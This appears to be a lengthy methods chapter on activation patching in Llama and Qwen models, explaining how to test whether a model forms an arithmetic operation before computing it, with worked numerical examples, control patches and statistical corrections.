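The same scores support testing for an operation before the model writes anything. Across Llama-3 8B and three Qwen models, chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the original problems and 58.7 on calculating a given expression, but only 6.7 on forming symbolic expressions. That last gain was 11.0 points for Llama-3 8B and 13.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but just over 1 for each of the two larger Qwen models. Written reasoning therefore did help the main model in the patching study somewhat with forming the expression.

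Changing the letters had little effect on scores. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the order of the letters, Llama-3 8B's score without written reasoning fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. With randomly chosen letters, it was 41.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 61.5% with the original letters, 61.9% with the reversed order and 58.0% with random letters. So these models did not depend heavily on x being the first quantity, although the scores measure only the expressions they wrote, not their internal states.

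GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and results differ on shorter problems. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, even the small Llama models were often better at calculating an expression than at forming it. One-step problems are therefore a good choice for patching, because difficult arithmetic is less likely to make a recombined answer fail.

Screening can remove a large part of the data. *A Four-Stage Decomposition* reports that Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.1% of its GSM-Symbolic problems when it had to answer directly, which left 1,200 of 5,000 for one analysis. A positive patching result on such a subset is evidence about how the model handles problems it can solve without written reasoning. It does not show that the model forms the right operation in general or reveal what went wrong in the other problems.

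The screen can also upset the balance between kinds of problem. In the study by Opedal and colleagues, LLaMA2 70B, answering directly, solved 24.0% of the problems with a helpful cue word and 16.2% of those with a misleading one. Out of 500 of each, about 120 and 81 would pass. An average over these would give too little weight to the misleading problems, which are the ones that can expose a cue-word shortcut. The experimenter should report how many problems of each kind pass, and give the patching results for each kind separately.

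## Running the patch and measuring its effect

Once the experimenter has screened the pairs, each one joins a symbolic source, such as Ann's x stickers of which she gives away y, to a concrete recipient, such as Ben's 8 stickers and 2 more. The basic procedure, which follows the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues give, is:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the residual stream at the last position after every layer.
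2. Run the model on the recipient prompt without a patch and record the scores of the possible answers.
3. Run the recipient prompt again. At the end of one chosen layer, replace the state at the last position with the state saved from the same layer of the source run.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the scores of the recombined answer, the recipient's own answer and a few other tokens.
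6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer, starting from a fresh recipient run each time. Then average the results for each layer over all pairs.

Each pair takes 34 runs with Llama-3 8B: one for the source, one for the unpatched recipient, and 32 with a patch. A set of 150 pairs takes 5,100 short runs.

Two checks catch many programming errors. Copying the recipient's own state into itself should change nothing, and a patch after the last layer should reproduce the source's prediction exactly. The experimenter should also say whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, because published studies differ.

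### Which layers can work

Studies of plain arithmetic, without a story, show why the layer matters. In an early one, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan mainly used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time between questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" When the two questions had different numbers, the largest effects came from the first MLP block at the number tokens and, at the last position, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLP blocks around layer 20. When only the operator differed, the pattern was similar but began at the operator token.

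Pairing questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, helps show whether a block carried the operands or the result. With these pairs, the effect of the MLP blocks around layer 20 fell sharply, while the effect of attention hardly changed. This suggests that attention brings the operands to the last position and the MLP blocks then produce the result.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) made similar swaps in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. They replaced the attention output at the last position of "78 + 62" with the one from "78 - 62". Doing this at layer 14 alone cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. They conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings in the numbers and the operator. When they translated intermediate states directly into words, however, "+" appeared reliably only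 at layer 37. An operator can affect the answer many layers before it can be decoded this way, which is a good reason to patch every layer, not just those where a word for the operation appears.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) found that operand information moves between positions within a short span of layers in Llama-3 8B. The study used a cut-down version of the model for sums such as A + B + C. In its first 15 layers, no position received information about the particular numbers at other positions. In the next two, layers 15 and 16 counting from 0, the last position could receive information from the others. Later layers computed the answer at the last position without further input from the others. This version still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Most of the transfer depended on a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block.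 With 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers removed, accuracy was still 95.5%, and three of the important heads each attended mainly to one operand.

A last-position patch relies on this transfer. If the experimenter patches Ben's run after layer 14, attention in layers 15 and 16 must still retrieve the 8 and the 2, using queries computed from the patched state. A state from a story about x and y might encode subtraction but produce queries that don't match the numbers in Ben's story. The recombined answer would then not appear, even though the patch had carried over the operation.

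A patch applied too late can carry a finished answer. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched between pairs of three-digit additions and counted how often the model gave the source prompt's sum.

| Layer (counting from 1) | Patch at the last position only | Patch at all earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) to 16 | 0% | About 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | About 0% |

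The change fits the result of Mamidanna and colleagues, because layer 17 counting from 1 is layer 16 counting from 0. In a table in Yan's study, accuracy also stayed above 99.9% when attention was turned off from layer 18 onwards but collapsed when it was turned off from layer 17, although this boundary is one layer earlier in the study's text.

Yan's measure detects only a complete answer, or everything needed to produce one, so the last position may have held other information before layer 17 despite the zeros in the upper row. Source and recipient both required addition, so a patch that carried only the operation would have changed nothing. A patch that carried one of the source's two numbers would also have scored zero, because the result would match neither sum.

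### Last position or a longer span

The sharp boundary seen in plain arithmetic may not hold in word problems. The cut-down model of Mamidanna and colleagues worked for "The sum of A and B is", but on two short word problems about cookies it solved only 0.5% and 2% of the cases that the full model solved. This is possibly because information about the numbers in a story passes through other positions, such as the noun after each number, before it reaches the last one. The cut-down model blocks these routes, but they stay open when only the last position is patched.

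This adds to the case for patching the last position, which every prompt has and which produces the answer.

Patching every position in the question, rather than only the last, could detect the operation at an earlier layer. In "How many stickers does Ann have left?", the model may form the operation at "left" and move it to the last position several layers later. But the question comes after both numbers, so its states in the recipient run may already contain information about the 8 and the 2, which the patch would erase. The span also has to line up token by token between the two prompts. Patching the whole question is therefore better as a follow-up, to find where an operation was before it reached the last position.

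### Residual stream, attention or MLP

If a residual-stream patch after layer 14 succeeds, the source prompt's operation was present at the patched position by that layer, but it may have come from any earlier layer. Replacing only layer 14's attention output tests what that layer moved from other positions, while replacing only its MLP output tests what it computed from the state already at the patched position.

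These narrower patches can miss an operation that is present. Suppose the attention outputs of layers 13 and 14 both carry "addition" to the last position of Ben's run. Replacing one leaves the other in place, and the model may still add. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller parts. That order suits this test because it is easier to look for the component that supplied the operation once there is evidence that the residual stream contains it.

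### One layer or several

Patching several layers at once can give stronger effects than patching them separately. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced MLP outputs on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they replaced several neighbouring layers together, the largest effect was typically at least 20% greater than the sum of the effects of replacing each layer separately. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, so the result applies to the whole group rather than to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

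Patching the residual stream at the last position after several layers has the same effect as patching it only after the last of those layers. No other position attends to the last one, so replacing the state after layer 13 can affect only later states at that same position. If the experimenter also replaces the state after layer 14, the second replacement overwrites any effect of the first.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports patching from prompts with correct examples of a task into prompts with shuffled examples. The tasks were translation into Spanish for a Llama model and changing verbs to the past tense for a Qwen model. Replacing the last-position state at one layer (8 for Llama, 7 for Qwen) had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and every later one. But the multi-layer patch had to reproduce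 the source's answer, because it copied the source's final state. The small effect shows that patching only the chosen layer was not enough, but it doesn't rule out success with a single later layer. With a symbolic source, patching every later layer would be useless, because the model would always output "x".

### Replacing a state or adding a difference

Because replacement brings over more than the operation, an experimenter may prefer to keep the recipient's state and add a difference between two average source states:

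new state = recipient's state + c × (average state for subtraction - average state for addition)

Features that both sets of source problems share, such as letters in place of numbers, should largely cancel out, which makes the method attractive as a control for them. Its weakness is that the experimenter chooses the multiplier c.

The results of Shih and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. The vectors they added produced 82% of the full effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the source and recipient states at that layer. Scaled down to that typical length, they produced less than 2%. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length as the intended one, derived from related differences or another task, worked at least as well. An experimenter who increases c until the answer changes may therefore learn little about the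 states the model normally uses. A value of 1 is the natural starting point, and any other value should be chosen using separate data.

A well-chosen addition can still change a state that the model later uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They changed the model's internal record of the bit without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the changed record in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed accordingly. The equivalent test in arithmetic is to change the 8 and the 2 and check that the answer follows the source's operation each time.

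### Exact patching or an estimate

Exact patching needs a new run for every state. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus:

estimated effect = gradient of the answer score with respect to the recipient's state · (source state - recipient state)

The gradient describes how the score responds to a very small change in the state, and the dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. One backward pass, the calculation also used to train the model, gives the gradients for all components at once. The estimate assumes that the score changes in proportion to the change in the state, even when that change is large.

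In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in attribution patching. For the five components with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the full range of effects on each of two tasks and 53% on factual recall. They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Correcting for curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes, reduced the error to 3.5% and 6.5% on the first two tasks, but only to 49% on factual recall.

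They advise estimating every component, flagging the estimates that curvature makes unreliable, and correcting those. On one smaller model, their suggested threshold flagged 89% of the seriously wrong estimates, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were seriously wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes running exact patches on a few components and using the errors in their estimates to adjust the rest.

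For one position and 32 layers, estimating the effects doesn't save enough compute to justify the risk of error. The leading error grows with the square of the change in the state, and moving from a story with numbers to one with letters may change the state a lot. Estimates are more useful for a later search over all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3 8B, where exact patches can then confirm the most promising heads.

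### Four measures

The simplest measure is the change in the log-probability of the recombined answer:

log-probability gain = its log-probability with the patch - its log-probability without the patch

In their cross-prompt tests, Cheng and colleagues plot the log-probabilities of the recombined answer and the recipient's own answer layer by layer. Log-probability shows whether an answer has become likely among all tokens, but it can rise just because a competing token's logit has fallen.

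The logit difference, D, compares the two answers directly:

D = logit of the recombined answer - logit of the recipient's own answer

The logit difference between two answers equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the normalizing term they share cancels out. It is unaffected by any change that raises or lowers both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the run can raise it by lowering the logit of the recipient's own answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) offers a partial safeguard for multiple-choice questions by comparing the change in one option's logit with the change in the average over all the options. In arithmetic, the other options could be numbers that none of the explanations predicts.

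The normalised effect puts D on a common scale:

normalised effect = (D with the patch - D without it) / (D in a reference run - D without the patch)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the patched run matches the reference run. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values can fall outside this range. The formula is undefined if the denominator is zero.

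A denominator close to zero is also a problem. Suppose three pairs have changes in D of 3, 3 and 1, and denominators of 6, 6 and 0.1. Their normalised effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 10, which average 3.7. Dividing the total change by the total denominator gives 7/12.1, or 0.58. Cheng and colleagues average the separate ratios in the experiment where they use this measure. Shih and colleagues divide the average change by the average denominator, which is equivalent to dividing the totals and is safer when some denominators are small.

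The last measure is the share of successful pairs:

success share = pairs whose top answer becomes the recombined answer / all pairs

Whether the recombined answer becomes the top token is the easiest result to understand, and it is the result needed to claim that the model actually gives that answer. But it misses any change that leaves the answer below first place. The experimenter should search the whole vocabulary for the top token, because 6 can become more likely than 10 and still be less likely than "x".

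Raw probability is a poor substitute for these measures. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda add that a probability already near zero can fall almost no further, so measuring probability can miss components that work against an answer.

Averages also need a margin of error. Shih and colleagues drew 2,000 random resamples of their 64 prompts and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. For word problems, resampling templates is better than resampling individual problems, because problems from the same template share wording and so are not independent.

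### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the vocabulary has only four tokens to keep the calculation short. The reference is the unpatched problem "Ben has 8 stickers and gives away 2".

| Run | Logit of "10" | Logit of "6" | Logit of "7" | Logit of "x" | Log-probability of "6" | D | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, no patch | 12 | 5 | 5 | 2 | -7.00 | -7 | 10 |
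| Recipient, patched at a middle layer | 10 | 9 | 5 | 7 | -1.35 | -1 | 10 |
| Reference | 5 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.00 | 7 | 6 |

The patch raises the log-probability of 6 by 5.65, so its probability goes from about 0.0009 to 0.26. The normalised effect is (-1 + 7)/(7 + 7) = 0.43. The top answer is still 10, with a probability of 0.70, so this pair counts as a failure in the success share. If every pair looked like this one, the success share would be zero even though the patch had a strong and consistent effect.

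Comparing 6 with 7 helps separate that effect from general damage. The logit of 7 does not change, but its log-probability rises by 1.65 because the logit of 10 falls. The log-probability of 6 rises by 4 more than that, and this extra rise needs an explanation specific to 6.

The example also shows why measures based on relative changes in probability need careful interpretation. Stolfo and colleagues mainly used the average of two such changes, the gain of one answer and the loss of the other. Here the gain would be about 283 and the loss about 0.4, so the average would depend almost entirely on how unlikely 6 was before the patch. They reached the same conclusions when they used differences in log-probability.

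### Why a symbolic source gives no ceiling

In many patching experiments, the source run is a natural reference for normalising the effect. Cheng and colleagues used it this way when they patched from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 5 - 3. In the source run, the model favours 8 over 2, so the logit difference there is what a fully successful patch would produce.

A symbolic source does not provide this. In Ann's run the model predicts "x", and the logits for 6 and 10 don't come from a calculation with 8 and 2. Suppose those logits are 2 and 2.5, and the logit for "x" is 14. D in the source run is then -0.5. Using that as the reference for the middle-layer patch gives 6/6.5 = 0.92, which looks like near-complete success even though the model still answers 10. If the source's logits for 6 and 10 were 2 and 8, D would be -6 and the same patch would score 6.

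A better reference is an unpatched run on a concrete problem that combines the source's operation with the recipient's numbers. The problem could be "Ben has 8 stickers and gives away 2" or Ann's story with 8 and 2 in place of x and y. Ann's story has the advantage of keeping the source's wording. The reference measures success only if the model correctly answers 6. In the example, this reference gives the more sensible score of 0.43.

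Even with a good reference, the normalised effect can be misleading at some layers. A patch after the last layer reproduces Ann's run, so D becomes -0.5 and the normalised effect is (-0.5 + 7)/14 = 0.46. That is slightly higher than at the middle layer, but the model now outputs "x", and the log-probability of 6 has fallen from -7 to -12. The score rises only because the source run gives 6 and 10 similar probabilities. An increase in D should count as evidence of a transferred operation only if the log-probability of 6 also rises.

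The reference comes from a run in which every position describes subtraction, while the patched run still contains Ben's story about getting more stickers, so the reference also doesn't show how much one patch can be expected to do. A fairer benchmark for a given layer is a patch from a concrete subtraction problem with different numbers, such as 9 - 4, into Ben's problem at the same layer. If that patch reaches 0.5 at a layer where the operands have not yet arrived, a symbolic patch that reaches 0.43 has transferred nearly as much.

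## Controls that separate the operation from other effects of patching

In the invented example, copying Ann's state (x - y) into Ben's problem (8 + 2) had a normalised effect of 0.43, but something other than subtraction could have caused it. The code might contain an error, or any disturbance of that size might lower the model's score for 10, the sum, more than its score for 6, the difference. A control is an extra patch that keeps one of these possible causes but leaves out the subtraction. If the control has as large an effect, the original result is not evidence that the patch carried over the operation.

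### Patches that should change nothing

A self-patch copies the recipient's state back into itself to check for faults in the code. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check reasoning steps, combines self-patches with plain reruns of the recipient.

However, a self-patch changes nothing even if the code reads and writes one position too early in every run, so it misses this error. A patch after the last layer exposes it, because the model will keep answering 10 instead of switching to "x". *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a last-layer patch as such a check, while *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves the last layer out of its patching results.

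### Random vectors of the same length

A state from another prompt may differ a lot from Ben's, and a large change might lower 10 whatever it contains. To test this, the experimenter keeps Ben's state and adds a random vector as long as the change that Ann's state made:

control state = recipient's state + length of (source state - recipient's state) × random vector of length 1

If Ann's state works because it carries subtraction, the random vectors may lower the logit for 10 but should not raise the logit for 6 more than the logit for 7. If they raise the logit difference D as much as Ann's state does, the original result can be explained without subtraction.

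Patching in random vectors can restore correct answers almost as often as patching in a real state from the source problem. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, added misleading text to GSM8K problems and tried to restore Llama-3 8B's correct answers by patching. With one kind of misleading text, a state from the same problem without that text restored 45 of 100 answers, while random vectors with a matching spread of values restored 42.3 on average. The 95% interval for the difference ran from -6.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the real state may have helped a little, but most of the recovery required nothing from the source problem. With another kind of misleading text, the real state restored 70% and the random vectors 52%.

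Having a larger effect than random vectors is still weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the ones that later layers use. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared 320 random vectors with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to go along with a user's mistakes. It measured the cosine between each random vector and that vector, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors in the same direction. The cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.014, and none of the random vectors had as large an effect as the real one.

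Luo and colleagues also made 320 stricter controls from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, reversing some of the pairs at random. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the test they had fixed in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the real vector, so they contained part of what they were supposed to leave out.

Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore includes control vectors scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. These controls still had almost no effect on the target behaviour. In Ben's problem, the experimenter could scale each random vector until it lowers the model's score for 10 as much as Ann's state does, then compare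 the scores for 6 and 7.

### A source with the same operation

Ben's problem requires addition. The prompt "Cara has x shells and finds y more" has a different name and topic, and letters instead of numbers, but it requires the same operation. If patching in a state from this prompt affects the answer only through the operation, 10 should still score higher than 6. A large rise in D would mean that changing the prompt is enough to shift the answer, even when the operation stays the same.

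The idea resembles the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The method treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which internal states an experimenter can exchange without affecting behaviour, and tests the claim by exchanging them. If the last-position state at layer 14 matters only for its operation, the states from any two addition stories should be interchangeable there, as should those from any two subtraction stories. Ann's state, for example, should have the same effect as one from another x - y story. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a source of this kind, with the same rule but different tokens, so any effect that survives the exchange cannot depend on the particular tokens.

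Cara's state also provides a baseline. Suppose it raises D from -7 to -5.5, a normalised effect of 1.5/14 = 0.11. Subtracting this from the 0.43 for Ann's state leaves about 0.32 for the difference between the two stories. Both sources lead to "x", so the influence of that shared feature should largely cancel out.

This control is useful only at layers where Ann's state changes the answer. *RouteVerify* points out that a statistically insignificant change is not the same as no change, so the whole confidence interval for the change should lie below a limit set in advance.

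### A source with a different operation

"Dan has x boxes with y pens in each" requires multiplication, so patching its state into Ben's problem should favour 16. It will probably also lower the score for 10, which is enough to raise D. Ann's state is therefore evidence for subtraction only to the extent that it raises D more than Dan's does. If the two raise D equally, the patches may only be making the model less likely to add.

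The experimenter can also patch each of the four operations into the same problem and measure the likelihood of all four answers each time. The subtraction source should increase the likelihood of 6 more than the other sources do, the multiplication source should do the same for 16, and the division source for 4. This pattern would not appear if patching only made 10 less likely.

This control is the most similar to the patch it checks, because Dan's state, like Ann's, comes from a real symbolic word problem, leads to "x" and conflicts with addition. The comparison may be too strict. If the model represents subtraction and multiplication partly through a shared signal that the problem is not addition, subtracting Dan's effect removes some real information about the operation. This control also doesn't account for cue words, so sources with misleading cues are still needed.

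### Letters without arithmetic

The format of a prompt can affect the answer by itself. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors from antonym prompts and added them to Llama-3.1-70B's state as it responded to the word "salty". A vector from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while a vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format, by 53 points.

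For Ben's problem, a control for format could be "Box x is red and box y is blue. Which box is red?" Like Ann's problem, it contains letters and has an answer that starts with "x", but it requires no arithmetic. Patching in its state should raise "x" and affect 6 and 7 about equally. If it raised 6 over 10 as much as Ann's state did, the letters alone could explain the result.

### Other layers and positions

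In Llama-3 8B, a patch at layer 5 should leave the answer at 10, because the operation should not reach the last position until well after that layer. If this patch also produced the recombined answer, the expected order of stages would be in doubt. As a control at another position, the experimenter can replace the state at "Ben" with the state at "Ann". A state at the first word cannot contain anything about giving stickers away, so a rise in the probability of 6 would point to a disturbance or an error.

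In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026; not the Cheng who led the word-problem study) patched between small tasks taught by examples in the prompt. In one pairing, they copied states from prompts about capitalising a word into prompts about repeating it. The patched model capitalised the word in 95% of 20 tests. Random sources and noise gave 0%, but the correct states in shuffled positions still gave 55%, more than half of the original effect. Cheng and Zhang write that all three controls gave 0%, but their table lists the 55%.

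Another control is to copy a state from the wrong layer of the source run. In Tai's experiments, the state from the right layer restored 45% of the answers in one case and 70% in another. The state from the wrong layer restored 50% in the first case and 12% in the second, so only the second result depended on the layer.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compares patches to selected attention heads with a control that patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Work on arithmetic across formats uses random-neuron patches in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues varied the templates, operations and layers.

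### A fully controlled example

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that combined several of these controls. Instead of word problems, it used three sequences of 16 items: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the binary strings 0000 to 1111. The operations were successor (the next item), predecessor (the previous item) and reflection (the item in the mirror-image position). The letters were items in a sequence, not symbols for unknown numbers like x and y in Ann's problem.

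Shan added a difference between two states and did not replace the whole state. For the number 3, it was:

operation difference = state when asked for the predecessor of 3 - state when asked for the successor of 3

Shan calculated this difference separately for each number, without averaging, and added it to a run that asked for the successor of a letter. The letter's position was always five higher than the number. Counting from a = 0, the number 3 was paired with i (item 8). Without the patch, the answer is j. If the difference changes "successor" into "predecessor", the answer should become h. The five-place shift distinguishes this result from a copied answer, which would be c (item 2), because the predecessor of 3 is 2.

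For each item, layer and direction (numbers to letters or letters to numbers), Shan also tested a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations and 32 random vectors of the same length. Shan ran four kinds of check that were expected to change nothing: adding zero, passing the state through unaltered, replacing it with itself during the run, and replacing it with a saved copy. All 1,344 of these checks in the final set of tests had exactly zero effect.

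The main results use a measure of effect that Shan calls normalised recovery. A value of 1 means the patched run favours h over j as strongly as an unpatched run on a prompt for the predecessor of i.

| Result | Normalised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 0.554 | 0.459 to 0.650 |
| After subtracting the average for random vectors | 0.520 | 0.422 to 0.621 |
| After subtracting the wrong-operation control | 0.267 | 0.193 to 0.339 |

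The wrong-operation control had an effect of about 0.287 by itself, which leaves less than half of the total for the particular change from successor to predecessor. With only the random vectors as a control, about 94% of the effect would have seemed to come from the operation. The wrong-operation control may have an effect because the score compares h with j, so anything that lowers j improves the score. A difference such as "reflection minus successor" could lower j by removing "successor", without adding "predecessor". Random vectors contain no operation, so they cannot test for this, which makes the wrong-operation control the most informative one in the study. The remaining effect also depended on the direction between numbers and letters, at 0.375 one way and 0.159 the other.

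Shan tested 36 candidates, each combining one of two prompt wordings, one of three pairs of sequences and one of six ordered pairs of operations. Shan used a construction set to choose layers 20 and 21, counting from 0, for all the candidates, and did not use a separate confirmation set until that choice and the construction results were final. To pass, a candidate had to show a positive effect in each direction and in both combined, before and after subtracting the controls, and remain significant after correction for 36 tests.

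Five candidates passed in the construction set and three in the confirmation set, but only one passed in both: the change from successor to predecessor between numbers and letters, with one of the wordings. Of the four that passed only in construction, Shan could not retest two because the model no longer answered the unpatched questions accurately enough. The other two were no longer significant after correction. One of the two that passed only in confirmation was the surviving change with the other wording, which hints that the effect does not depend on a single wording. Shan did not count this candidate, following rules fixed beforehand.

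The evidence is careful, but it covers only one candidate in one model and comes from one researcher. Both sets cover the same 16 items, so the confirmation does not show that the effect extends to new numbers or letters. A repeat with different patching software gave the same estimates, which makes a coding error less likely but is not an independent replication. The difference might also encode "two places earlier" rather than "predecessor", because the two answers are always two places apart. Shan reduced this risk by choosing layers before the one where patches began to transfer the answer, but those layers could still contain part of the answer.

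### Separate templates for choosing and testing

An experimenter who patches each of the 32 layers and reports only the best one tends to overstate the effect, because that layer's score is partly due to chance. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, encountered this problem when searching Mistral-7B's 1,024 attention heads for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched survey data. For groups defined by age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 on the data used to choose it, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on held-out data. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. In one of the held-out tests, Robbani chose the head using three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth.

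With 150 pairs of addition and subtraction word-problem templates, the experimenter could use 75 pairs to choose the layers and keep 75 for the final test. All the problems from one pair should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a layer that works only for a particular wording could appear to succeed on new data. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, keeps new paraphrases separate from eight templates used for exploration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends testing patches on held-out families of prompts, along with patches of unrelated states.

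A range of layers is a safer choice than a single one. Tai repeatedly split the problems into random halves and looked for the best layer in each. In the three cases with the clearest effects, the best layer was the same in both halves in only 33%, 0% and 49% of splits. But the group of layers that did well in one half outperformed the rest in the other half by 18 to 45 percentage points.

Held-out data can confirm an effect at the chosen layer, but not that the layer was the right choice. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports choosing layer 39 using 25 items and replicating the main effect in 55 others. A different search might have led to another layer, as happened with a second family of tasks.

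### Counting templates

Resampling templates instead of individual problems matters more when problems from the same template give similar effects. If each template has m problems, and the effects for any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent problems by this factor:

variance factor = 1 + (m - 1) × r

With 150 templates, three problems from each and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 2.6, so the 450 problems give only about as much information as 173 independent ones. Resampling whole templates, with all their problems, accounts for this correlation.

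Each patching result involves two templates, which complicates the resampling. If Ann's template supplies the state for five recipients, those five results are related. The simplest remedy is to use each template in only one pairing. Otherwise, linked pairings should be resampled together. *RouteVerify* handles a similar problem by sorting 290 pairs into 235 groups by source problem and resampling the groups.

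### Correcting for many tests

If 32 layers are tested independently, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 - 0.95^32 = 81%. Neighbouring layers are related, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the problem in a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, some of the network's internal measurements appeared significantly related to whether a review was positive.

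Four operations give 12 ordered pairs of different operations, so testing each pair at 32 layers takes 384 tests. Using separate templates to choose one range of layers reduces this to 12. The Holm correction then multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Shan's surviving candidate had the second-smallest of 36 p-values, so the correction multiplied its p-value of 0.000198 by 35, giving 0.0069.

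If the experimenter still wants to search all the layers, a sign-flip test can allow for how closely they are related:

1. For each template pair and layer, calculate how much more the correct source raises D than the wrong-operation source does.
2. Choose some template pairs at random and reverse the sign of their results at every layer.
3. Average over the pairs at each layer and record the largest average.
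4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the largest average is at least as large as the one in the real data.

Robbani used a test of this kind for patches at 32 layers. The 240 results for each type of group came from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. For one type, treating the 240 results as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005, but treating the 12 pairs as the units gave 0.066, which is not significant. The p-value at layer 11 was 0.0020, which needed no correction for searching across layers because an earlier analysis had singled out that layer.

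The number of random vectors also limits how small a p-value can be. A p-value from comparing the real patch with B random ones cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). With 32 random vectors the minimum is 0.03, so multiplying by two to correct for two tests would raise it above 0.05. Correcting for 32 layers in the same way would require at least 639 random vectors to reach 0.05. Luo and colleagues found that their initial 100 random vectors could not meet their threshold whatever the result, so they used 320. Shan avoided this limit by using the 32 random vectors only as a baseline and calculating p-values from sign flips over the 16 items.

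For Ann's state in Ben's problem, the main controls are:

| Control | Rival explanation | Expected result if the patch carries subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's own state | Software error | No change at all |
| Random vector of the same length | Any disturbance | 6 gains no more than 7 |
| Another story that calls for x + y | Change of prompt | 10 keeps its lead over 6 |
| A story that calls for x × y | General push away from 10 | 16 gains most, and 6 gains less than with Ann's state |
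| Letters without arithmetic | Format alone | "x" rises, and 6 gains no more than 7 |
| Other layers and positions | An effect that does not depend on place | 6 does not overtake 10 |
| Held-out templates | Lucky choice of layer or wording | 6 still gains at the chosen layers |

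## What the symbolic-to-concrete test found

Cheng and colleagues first identified the layers where Llama-3 8B forms the operation, collects the numbers and does the calculation. They then patched activations between problems, starting with pairs of concrete problems and ending with patches from symbolic problems into concrete ones. They conclude that the model follows an "abstract-then-compute" order, forming the operation and then applying it to the numbers in a single pass, before it writes anything. They released the study as a preprint with long appendices and published it with the same abstract in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

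### Finding the layers

To read the internal states, they used logit attribution, which treats a state from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer:

score of a token = output vector of that token · normalised state

The output vector is the token's row in the matrix that converts the model's final state into logits. Cheng and colleagues calculated these scores at the last position, at four points in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each is added. They tracked tokens for the two operands, the answer and the operation (such as "+", "add" and "addition").

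For addition problems, attention began moving the operation to the last position around layers 13 and 14. At about the same depth, the score of "+" relative to "-" began to differ between addition and subtraction problems. The researchers infer that earlier layers hold only generic information about operators, not the particular operation. The operands reached the last position at layers 15 and 16, and the answer began to emerge at layer 18, mainly through the MLP blocks.

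A high score for "+" is only a correlation, so they also patched attention outputs, MLP outputs and whole layers, using two kinds of concrete pair:

- The numbers match but the operations differ. One person buys and another eats, and both stories use 5 and 3. The effects of patching attention outputs and whole layers began to rise at layer 13.
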